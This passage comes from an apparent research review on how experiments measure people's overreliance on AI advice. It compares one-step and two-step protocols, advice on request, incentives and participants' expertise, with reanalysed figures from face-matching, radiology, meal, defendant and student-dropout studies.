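On any one measure, the two-step group relied on the aid slightly less than the one-step group, by five to seven points. But a reader who compared the raw 60% from a one-step paper with the conditional 40% from a two-step paper would conclude that answering first had cut overreliance by a third, and one who compared the one-step excess of 35 points with the same 40% might conclude that answering first had made it worse.

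Even within the two-step protocol, researchers disagree on what to call each result. Raees and Papangelis describe three naming systems: the traditional view, the newer "appropriateness" view, and a "dominance" view based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. Two of their 22 studies used the dominance view. The table applies all three systems to the 100 people above, who all received wrong advice.

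| First answer | Final answer | People | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 30 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |

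The traditional view therefore gives 55% overreliance, and the appropriateness view gives 40%. Papers that use the appropriateness view often report the complement, relative self-reliance, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A higher relative self-reliance means less overreliance. Here it is 45/75, or 60%.

Eight of the radiologists who worked in two steps made 10,560 judgements and changed 70 after seeing the AI's. That is 0.7% of all their judgements, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final judgements matched the AI's 89% of the time. None of these percentages measures overreliance, because each includes cases where the AI was right as well as cases where it was wrong. But a reader who saw only the 89% might suspect that the radiologists often deferred to the AI, when they rarely did.

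*Beyond AI advice* pools experiments of both kinds. Six of its ten datasets include the answers participants gave before seeing advice. For the other four, the researchers used unaided groups to infer how often people switched to the advice. They report that people rejected wrong advice in 80% of disagreements. The remaining 20% is therefore an average of observed and inferred switches, which depend on different assumptions.

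### Is the first answer what people would have said alone?

The two-step calculation assumes that participants' first answers are as accurate as they would be without the aid. But participants who know that advice is coming may put less effort into the first answer. Suppose that expecting advice lowers the number of right first answers from 75 to 60 in every 100, and that 40% of those 60 participants then switch to the wrong answer. That leaves 36 right answers, which is 39 fewer than the 75 in an unaided group, a drop of 52%. The conditional rate is still 40% because it leaves out the 15 right answers lost before the advice appeared.

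Researchers can check whether participants' first answers are a fair baseline by adding an unaided group and comparing its accuracy with that of the first answers. If the two match, the baseline is probably fair. If the first answers are worse, participants may be saving effort. If they are better, having to commit to an answer may have made participants more careful than usual. The unaided group cannot show whether answering first changes how people treat the advice.

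Default answers also affect what can be measured. Fogliato and colleagues set every finding to "no" in advance, so a radiologist's first "no" could mean that they had looked and seen nothing, or that they had not considered the finding. If they changed the answer to "yes" after an AI flag, this would count as a switch whether the flag had overturned a considered judgement or prompted them to look for the first time.

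Some researchers collect all the first answers in a separate round. In one dataset in *Beyond AI advice*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 video clips, then diagnosed them again with AI advice at least two weeks later. The gap makes it harder to remember earlier answers, but people do not always give the same diagnosis twice. If an endoscopist would have changed 10% of correct diagnoses even without advice, a measured switch rate of 20% could include up to 10 percentage points that the AI did not cause. A group that does both rounds without advice would show how large this share is.

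Asking for an answer after each part of the advice can show which part changed someone's mind. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers whether X-rays showed an abnormality. The participants answered alone, then again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Because the heatmap always came first, the experiment measures the diagnosis's effect only on people who had already seen a heatmap.

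### What happens when the aid agrees?

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a participant's first answer matches the advice, and Guo and colleagues leave such trials out of their definition of reliance. Suppose two people give the same right answer, one certain and the other guessing, and the aid agrees with both. The certain one ignores the advice, while the guesser takes it as confirmation and stops thinking. Only the guesser relied on the aid, but the records are identical because both people kept their answers.

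This becomes overreliance when the aid agrees with a mistake. In the example, 25 people began with the aid's wrong answer. Perhaps five of them would have caught their error on a second look if the aid had not reassured them. The conditional rate excludes all 25 because their answers did not change, so it misses those five.

The confidence ratings in *More Isn't Always Better* could reveal some of this. If someone's confidence rises from 3 to 6 after the AI agrees with them, the advice probably had an effect even though the answer stayed the same. But confidence can also rise because the person has considered the question twice. A control group that gets a second look without advice would separate the two effects and show how many people correct themselves unprompted.

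Numerical estimates have the same limitation. Researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and finishes at 50 has a weight of 0.5. If the first estimate was already 60, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Advice on request

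Participants can also choose whether to see the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In half of the trials the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs, and in the other half participants could press a key to see it before answering. This protocol records whether participants asked to see the verdict and what they answered, but not what they thought before asking.

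Participants followed the AI more when they had asked for its verdict. This may be because people ask when they are unsure, and unsure people are both easier to persuade and more likely to be wrong already. Suppose 40 of 100 people ask for advice on the earlier question, and 34 of those 40 (85%) end up with the aid's wrong answer. If 20 of the 40 would have been wrong anyway, the aid misled 14 of the other 20, or 70%. Researchers who used the unaided group's 25% as the baseline would get (85 − 25)/75, or 80%, because they would be comparing unsure people with everybody.

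Comparing whole groups avoids the problem. If five of the 60 people who did not ask are also wrong, the group has 39 wrong answers, 14 more than the baseline. The offer of advice therefore misled 14 of the 75 who would have been right, or 19%. This figure describes the effect of making an aid available, while the 70% describes its effect on people who use it. To estimate the effect on users without guessing, researchers can ask for a first answer before offering the advice.

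In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, asking went with less reliance. The AI could also rate the similarity of the two faces as a percentage, and people followed the AI less when they had asked for this rating than when it appeared automatically. Perhaps they wanted to check the AI's verdict rather than adopt it, but a record of key presses can't show why they asked.

### Advice only when the participant disagrees

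In a further experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed the AI's verdict only if it contradicted the participant's first answer. They recorded the first answer on every trial and a final answer after each contradiction, which is enough to calculate the switch rate. How participants interpret a missing verdict remains unknown. Anyone who understands the rule can infer that the AI agrees, so participants can still get confirmation without seeing a verdict.

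Showing advice only when it disagrees with the participant's answer also changes how accurate the aid seems. Kokje and colleagues' AI was right on 92.5% of face pairs. If participants are right on 80% and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will see right advice on 18.5% of pairs (0.20 × 0.925) and wrong advice on 6% (0.80 × 0.075). About a quarter of the advice they see will be wrong, although the AI is wrong on only 7.5% of pairs. People who judge the aid by the advice they see may therefore trust it less than its overall accuracy warrants.

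### When there is no single piece of advice

These protocols are all designed for advice that arrives at a definite moment. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot has no such moment, because users ask, refine and ask again, and the replies can shape how they see the problem long before they settle on an answer. Researchers can still ask for an answer before the conversation starts, as Jones and colleagues did with their students. This shows whether the answer changed after the conversation, but not which part of the conversation changed it.

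In writing or planning tasks, participants may not have a first answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the user's draft, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph, and tracking how much of the chatbot's output people adopt from one turn to the next. These measures show how much of the text came from the chatbot. To measure overreliance, researchers would also have to establish which adopted parts were wrong and whether the user could have done better alone.

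## Does answering first make people rely less on the aid?

Researchers often ask participants to answer before showing them the advice, so that they can count how often people change their minds. Some propose the same procedure as a way to reduce overreliance, because people who have already thought about a case may be harder to mislead. If they are right, experiments that use it will underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the advice appears together with the case.

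The argument that answering first reduces reliance rests partly on anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information one receives and adjust too little. Someone who sees "likely to drop out" beside a student's record may look mainly for signs of trouble, while someone who read the record first has their own starting point. People also find it hard to reverse a decision, which Fogliato and colleagues connect with research on sunk costs, cognitive dissonance and confirmation bias. This reluctance should protect people from wrong advice but also make them reject right advice.

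Answering first could also make people rely more on the aid. Writing down an answer can show people how unsure they are. Someone who sees the advice with the case can skim past it, but someone who has just answered sees that the advice contradicts their answer and is asked to decide again. They may reasonably take the disagreement as a sign that they made a mistake.

Both effects can occur at once. Answering first reduces overreliance only if the aid then misleads fewer of the people who would have been right on their own. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this happens.

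### Evidence that answering first helps

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that later studies cite in support of answering first. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

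In two designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others used what Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, which make it harder to accept a suggestion quickly. Participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, press a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covers 199 people. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

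| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals on which the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time when they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, because they also followed the AI's correct suggestions less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues read the results the same way. Forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right. By these figures, they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI erred on more than about 21% of cases (5 ÷ 24).

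The experiment does not show what answering first does by itself. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing functions and found no significant differences between them, but with the data split three ways they could easily have missed a real one. One of the three, a 30-second wait, required no written answer and may have produced much of the effect. In another experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

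Fogliato and colleagues isolated the effect of timing. They assigned 11 veterinary radiologists to see the AI's assessment with each X-ray and 8 to see it after making a provisional diagnosis. The first group reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and the second reported 65%. Most of the gap came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, of which the first group reported 76% and the second 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

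When the AI was wrong about findings that experts tend to agree about, radiologists who saw its assessment immediately were right 62% of the time, and those who answered first were right 66% of the time. Each finding was either present or absent, so a radiologist who was wrong in these cases must have agreed with the AI. The two groups therefore ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 38% and 34% of these findings. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so chance could explain the difference.

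When the AI was right, the group who answered first disagreed with it 6% of the time and the other group 4%. This small gap matters more than the gap when the AI was wrong, because the AI was right on about 94% of findings overall. If that rate holds here, then per 1,000 findings, answering first would add about 19 errors where the AI was right and prevent about two where it was wrong.

The radiologists who answered first avoided overreliance largely by ignoring the AI. They hardly ever revised a diagnosis after seeing the AI's, so nearly all the mistakes in their 34% are ones they would have made alone.

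### When a first answer does not protect the second

A correct first answer helps only if people keep it after seeing the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 Spanish participants, who read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system agreed with the statements about the first two defendants and contradicted those about the third. One group judged each defendant, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed their judgement. The other group saw the AI's assessment before judging.

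Agudo and colleagues conclude that people judge more accurately if they do so before seeing wrong advice. In the first group, 66% judged the third defendant correctly, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's error. But the 66% comes from people who had not yet seen the error, so it is an unaided baseline. To learn whether answering first protects people, we have to look at what both groups decided with the AI's wrong assessment in front of them:

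| Decision on the third defendant | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the witness statements | 32 | 26 |
| Chose "medium" | 32 | 35 |
| Adopted the AI's assessment | 10 | 15 |

Of the people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and only 32 were right afterwards. Most of those who ended up wrong had changed their answer to "medium", so a count of people who adopted the AI's assessment would leave them out. The group who judged first still did slightly better on both measures, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

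A second experiment with 260 people and nine defendants gave a similar result. The AI was wrong about three defendants, and 21% of participants who judged first adopted at least one of its wrong assessments, compared with 24% of those who saw the AI first. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of judging first to 7 points against it, so judging first could be moderately helpful or slightly harmful.

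The face-matching experiments show that the method of counting can easily make answering first look protective. In one, 86 people each judged 120 pairs of photographs, 40 without advice, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the photographs, and 40 with the verdict shown only if it contradicted their first answer. The AI was wrong on three pairs in every 40.

Kokje and colleagues report overreliance as a share of all decisions. It was 2.12% when the verdict appeared with the photographs and 0.9% when it appeared only after a disagreement. But the 0.9% covers only people who switched to a wrong verdict. In another 1.92% of decisions, the person's first answer already matched the AI's error, so no verdict appeared. Dividing the figures by how often the AI was right or wrong gives a fairer comparison:

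| | Verdict with the photographs | Verdict only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant ended with its answer | 28% | 38% |
| AI right: participant ended with the wrong answer | 6.0% | 4.3% |

The 38% consists of 26% who had chosen the wrong answer on their own and 12% who switched to it. If the 26% is a fair baseline, a wrong verdict misled only two or three people in every 100 when it was shown with the photographs, and 12 in every 100 when it was shown after participants had answered. When the AI was wrong, participants were significantly less accurate if they had answered before seeing its verdict.

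Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. The table shows the opposite for this experiment, where people who answered first accepted more of the AI's errors and rejected fewer of its correct verdicts. Kokje and colleagues' conclusion better fits their experiment on requested advice. When participants had to request the verdict, they did so on only 27% of trials, and on pairs the AI had judged correctly they were slightly less accurate than when the verdict appeared automatically.

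### An experiment in which answering first backfired

Spillner and colleagues compared the two protocols directly. They recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 second-year students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and decided whether each student was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. A simulated AI also gave a prediction for each student.

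The researchers simulated the AI because real models were right more than 95% of the time on these data, which would have given participants little reason to use their own judgement. They picked the students and the four wrong predictions at random. Participants received no feedback until the end.

One group of 152 participants saw the prediction with the record, and another group of 146 decided before seeing the prediction and could then change their answer. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts in the record that best fitted the prediction.

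People who answered first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions. The abstract understates this, reporting only that there was no evidence of a reduction. The results section reports a coefficient of 0.46 in a logistic model (p = 0.001), so answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (e^0.46), with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 to 2.1.

Participants accepted about half of the AI's wrong predictions overall. We can infer this because they agreed with the AI about 73% of the time and were correct about 73% of the time. Agreement and accuracy are the same for the students the AI got right, so they must also have been about equal for the four it got wrong, where participants could either agree with the AI or be correct. Given that average, a 1.6-fold difference in odds means that people accepted about 45% of the wrong predictions when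 they saw the prediction immediately and about 56% when they answered first.

Neither explanations nor their interaction with the protocol had a significant effect on overreliance. The effect of explanations on participants' trust ratings did depend on the protocol. Among people who answered first, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among the others, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. A researcher who tested explanations with only one protocol could conclude that they raise trust or that they lower it, depending on which protocol was used.

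Spillner and colleagues found the increase in overreliance surprising. Because the stakes were imaginary, they would have expected careless participants to accept the prediction if they saw it immediately and to keep their own answer if they gave one first. They suggest that people who had spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's prediction afterwards. The experiment did not measure openness, but people who answered first spent longer on the whole study, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

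If answering first had made people more open to advice in general, they should also have accepted more of the right predictions. Overall agreement with the AI rose by three or four points (coefficient 0.18, p = 0.06). But the 11-point rise in agreement on the four students, out of 15, whose predictions were wrong accounts for about three of those points. Answering first therefore seems to have made people accept more wrong advice but not much more right advice.

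One possible reason is that these four students had unusually misleading records. If one student's record made the AI's wrong prediction especially convincing on a second look, that record could have caused much of the increase, and the researchers' model did not account for this. The experiment is good evidence that answering first can increase overreliance, but not that it usually does.

The increase could also come from worse first answers rather than more switching, because Spillner and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction, whether or not the person had switched. Worse first answers are unlikely to explain much, since first answers were right 67% of the time, close to the 70% that people scored without an AI in a pilot study. The switch rate for wrong predictions alone would show whether switching increased.

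### Why do the results conflict?

The table shows how often people in each experiment ended up with the aid's wrong answer, counting all agreements the same way. The figures for students are the rough estimates above.

| Task | Participants | Advice with the case | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals | 199 online participants | 64% | 48% (pooled with two other forcing functions) |
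| X-rays | 19 veterinary radiologists | 38% | 34% |
| Defendants (first experiment) | 150 online participants | 20% | 14% |
| Face pairs | 86 online participants | 28% | 38% (shown only after a disagreement) |
| Students | 298 online participants | about 45% | about 56% |

Feedback can't explain the differences, because Spillner and colleagues withheld it and none of the other researchers describe giving it during the main trials. Giving feedback might change all of the results, though, because people who get none have little to judge an aid by except how often it agrees with them.

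Expertise seems to affect how firmly people hold to a first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the radiologists changed about 5% of their diagnoses, while participants changed about 35% of their predictions about students and 44% of their judgements about faces. But expertise cannot explain why answering first lowered overreliance in the task about meals and raised it in the task about students, since neither group was expert. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed patients before seeing the AI's suggestions, while residents used the AI as they worked, so any difference between the two groups could come from training or timing.

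Task difficulty does not match the pattern either. Without advice, people answered correctly about 66% of the time on the defendant the AI got wrong and about 74% of the time on the face pairs it got wrong. Yet answering first seemed to help slightly with the defendants and do harm with the faces.

Part of the conflict comes from how the experiments counted overreliance. The face-matching experiment seemed to show less overreliance when people answered first, but only because Kokje and colleagues left out people whose first answers matched the AI's errors. Counting everyone the same way removes that result, but the results for meals and for students still conflict.

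The most promising explanation is that answering first can prevent only the harm that immediate advice, the comparison condition, would have done, and this harm differed greatly between the experiments. With the meals, an immediate wrong suggestion cut correct choices from 49% to 8%. Participants also saw a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the list left out the right answer. With the face pairs, an immediate wrong verdict raised wrong answers by only two or three points above the baseline. Answering first therefore had hardly any harm to prevent there, and confronting people with a disagreement could only make things worse.

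The students fit this explanation if immediate predictions did little harm. We can use the published averages to estimate how often students would have matched the AI's wrong predictions without seeing them. If the final answers of people who answered first agreed with about 75% of predictions, and these people switched in 35% of disagreements, about 62% of their first answers matched the AI's. Since 67% of those first answers were right, they must have matched about 40% of the wrong predictions. Immediate predictions raised that figure by about five points, to 45%, while predictions shown after a first answer raised it by about 16. These estimates are rough, because small changes in the averages would move them by several points.

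Researchers could test this explanation by varying how persuasive the immediate advice is, using the same cases and both protocols. If the explanation is right, answering first should reduce overreliance when the immediate advice is persuasive and increase it when people would otherwise ignore the advice.

### Keeping the judgements independent

Another way to avoid anchoring is never to show people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* tests this in a simulation using ten datasets from earlier experiments. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer casts the deciding vote. The simulation pairs people who had judged the same cases without help.

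The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The losses show that answering independently does not protect people from an aid's errors. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody checks it. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, perhaps because the AI's errors tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. People who received advice and disagreed with it rejected wrong answers 80% of the time, but when the AI was right, they accepted its answer in only 34%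 of disagreements, compared with 71% for the second person.

This doesn't show that a first answer commits people to their own view, because the two groups aren't comparable: only one has already chosen an answer. Someone who has disagreed with the AI has already found a reason to choose the other answer, and would often choose it again if asked a second time. A fairer comparison would be a person who answered first and saw no advice.

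The reanalysis pools experiments that gave advice before people answered with experiments that gave it afterwards, and never compares the two, so it does not show which order is better. One of its ten datasets comes from an experiment that compared them. In that experiment, 531 people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and some saw a risk score before answering while others saw it afterwards. Fogliato and colleagues report no anchoring and no difference in performance. The reanalysis uses only the people who answered before seeing the score.

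Average accuracy cannot show whether people rely too much on an aid, since most advice is right. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first could still have made the doctors more or less likely to accept the AI's errors.

### A measuring instrument and an intervention

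A two-step protocol measures people's unaided answers, but it also changes how they respond to advice. Its results therefore apply to aids that make people commit to an answer first, not to products that display their advice immediately. The experiments above suggest that people could rely on those products either more or less.

Spillner and colleagues recommend using the two-step protocol to learn how people's judgement complements the AI's, and testing any product with the protocol its users will follow. They suggest that showing advice immediately may suit real applications better, but one experiment with four wrong predictions is limited evidence for that. For a hospital that already requires a provisional diagnosis, the two-step protocol is the realistic one.

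Researchers who want to measure how people change their answers after advice, and also want a result that applies to immediate advice, can randomly assign people to three groups. One group answers without help, another sees the advice with the case, and the third answers first, then sees the advice and can revise. Comparing the unaided answers with the third group's first answers shows whether those first answers are a fair baseline. Comparing the final answers of the two groups that get advice shows the effect of timing.

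Detecting a difference like 45% against 56% with the usual 80% chance takes a fairly large sample, about 320 people in each group if each person sees one planted error. If each person sees four errors, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, it takes about 150 per group, close to the group sizes in the student experiment. This calculation ignores differences between cases, so the errors should also rotate across many more than four cases.

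## Do incentives, stakes and the choice of participants change the result?

Participants in an experiment may accept wrong advice because they have no good reason to check it. Those recruited online often earn a flat fee and lose nothing by being wrong, so a 60% acceptance rate for an aid's errors among them is weak evidence of how doctors would treat the same errors. The same rate among motivated experts would probably mean the aid is dangerous.

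Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting advice can be sensible even for somebody who is better at the task than the aid. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. If the person is right with probability P_H and the aid with probability P_AI, accepting the aid's answer pays at least as well as working it out when

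P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an aid is right 60% of the time, and the person values the effort of thinking at 2 pence. If a right answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one costs nothing, the person does better by accepting any aid that is right more than about 47% of the time, so accepting the 60% aid is better. If a right answer earns 60 pence, that threshold rises to about 77%, and the person does better by thinking. If nothing is at stake, accepting is always better.

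Some evidence fits this account. In one of Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, the most obvious explanation made the AI's errors very easy to spot, and overreliance fell to 0%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment fits less well. Some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should have made thinking harder and wrong advice more tempting. When these participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time, compared with 75% for participants with no time limit. But people who ran out of time could not follow the advice, which may have hidden an increase in reliance.

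### A bonus and feedback together

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the clearest evidence that motivation matters. They recruited 450 people online to solve seven puzzles each, six with the assistant available and one, at a random position, without it. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got no bonus and no feedback.

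| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, when consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Puzzles solved without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

(The paper puts 238 people in the group with the bonus and 212 in the other, but its averages and standard errors fit only if these numbers are the other way round.)

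The bonus and feedback made people reject wrong advice twice as often, though they still accepted it 58% of the time. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of all advice.

But the people with the bonus and feedback were much better at the puzzles without help. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 points (42.4 − 30.7) in the group without a bonus, which is 28% of the puzzles they would have solved alone. It lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, or 29%, in the group with the bonus and feedback. By this measure, wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The comparison is rough, because each person attempted only one puzzle without the assistant, and the 95% margin on the difference between 28% and 29% is about ±16 points.

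Since the researchers always gave the bonus and feedback together, nobody can tell which had the effect. The bonus made a wrong answer more expensive. The feedback showed people that the assistant was wrong about half the time, which would justify checking its answers even without a bonus. Separating the two effects would take four groups: bonus alone, feedback alone, both, and neither.

The existing data could provide some evidence, because participants answer the first puzzle before receiving any feedback. A difference between the groups there would come from the bonus or from expecting feedback. But only about 50 people per group would have consulted an assistant that was wrong on that puzzle, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

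### Money without feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the payment in three of their experiments on film details. Half the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

| Correct answers | Without AI, no money | Without AI, money | With AI, no money | With AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
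| Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Monetary incentives raised average accuracy from about 9% to 16% when the advice was wrong. The comparable rise in the puzzle experiment was from 30.7% to 45.5%. The 20% and 42% figures for that experiment measure how often participants rejected advice, not how often they answered correctly.

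Measured against what people could do alone, money helped more with the films. Without it, wrong advice cost participants about two-thirds of the answers they would have got right. With it, the loss was a little under half. The bonus and feedback left the equivalent figure for the puzzles unchanged at just under 30%. (The loss is lower for the puzzles partly because people consulted the assistant on only about half of them.)

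Accuracy stayed low mainly because most participants could not find the right answer. Extra effort cannot recover a forgotten detail of a film the way it can solve a puzzle. Money made no difference to unaided accuracy in Studies 3 and 4, so even participants who ignored the AI completely would have got only about 27% right. People who rejected the advice often had no other answer to give. "I don't know" answers with the AI rose from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and from 1% to 7% in Study 4, and these count as rejecting the advice but not as correct.

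The money also gave participants no reason to think the advice was wrong. Under these rules, answering is expected to earn money only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, participants with both AI and money were right 17% of the time, but their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, so by their own estimate they would gain by answering. By the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 lost about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

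Participants with money at stake asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3). But accuracy rose by about as much in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, so money must also have led people to overrule advice they had already seen.

### Paying people not to follow the aid

Researchers can also pay people directly for working things out themselves. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

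| | 6p per right answer | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI's answer accepted, where people do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI's answer accepted, where the AI does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but mostly on images where the AI was more accurate than the participants, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

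Some of the apparent fall in reliance was also not real. Participants who could earn the bonus on every image chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches must be honest, since people who solve an image themselves will often reach the same answer when the AI is right. But participants also admitted to choosing "solve" just for the money. Counting only clicks on "accept" would have shown a large drop in overreliance among people who were still copying the AI.

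### Why staying alert costs more as errors become rarer

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that paying people to monitor an aid becomes more expensive as the aid improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose an employer pays a bonus B for each right answer, so that a missed error costs the worker B. By the earlier checking threshold, a check is worth the effort only if

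B > c/(pd)

Here c is the cost of a check, p the aid's error rate and d the chance that a check catches an error. If a check costs 5 cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, the employer has to pay:

| Aid's error rate | Bonus needed for each right answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.125 |
| 10% | $0.625 |
| 2% | $3.13 |
| 0.5% | $12.50 |

The employer also has to pay this on nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right whether or not anyone checked it.

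Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on which answers are right, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, however the bonus is designed. For some schemes it might grow more slowly than in the table.

Their remedy is to plant errors. Suppose the employer makes the aid wrong on a random 5% of cases and pays a bonus only to people who catch one of these errors. With the same cost of checking, the bonus has to be $1.25, but the employer pays it on only about 4% of cases. The bonuses therefore average 5 cents per case, however rarely the aid errs by itself. The scheme works only if people cannot tell the planted errors from ordinary cases.

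Bastani and Cachon's argument limits what we can conclude from laboratory incentives. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, so a check that always found the error was worth about 10 cents to a participant who earned 20 cents per right answer (ignoring the lottery). If the assistant had been wrong 1% of the time, the same check would have been worth a fifth of a cent. A bonus that reduces overreliance in an experiment with many errors could therefore have no effect in a workplace where errors are rare.

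The model assumes that people care only about pay and effort, but many professionals check the AI's work for other reasons, such as concern for a patient or fear of losing their licence. In its summary of the research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative doubts that professional norms alone can keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but that doubt follows from the model, not from evidence about professionals.

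### Crowd workers, students and doctors

Recruiting online instead of through a university seems to matter little. Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants rejected wrong advice about as often as the online participants who got no bonus (20.2% and 20.0%), and the two groups solved the puzzles about equally well when working alone.

Professional expertise is harder to assess. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants saw 21 photographs of children's eardrums and diagnosed each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then diagnosed the same photographs again, in a new order, with what they took to be an AI's estimates. One of the researchers had made up the estimates, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis for three photographs.

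The table covers only those three. The last column is an estimate from the paper's published ratios.

| Clinical experience | People | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Right diagnoses given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

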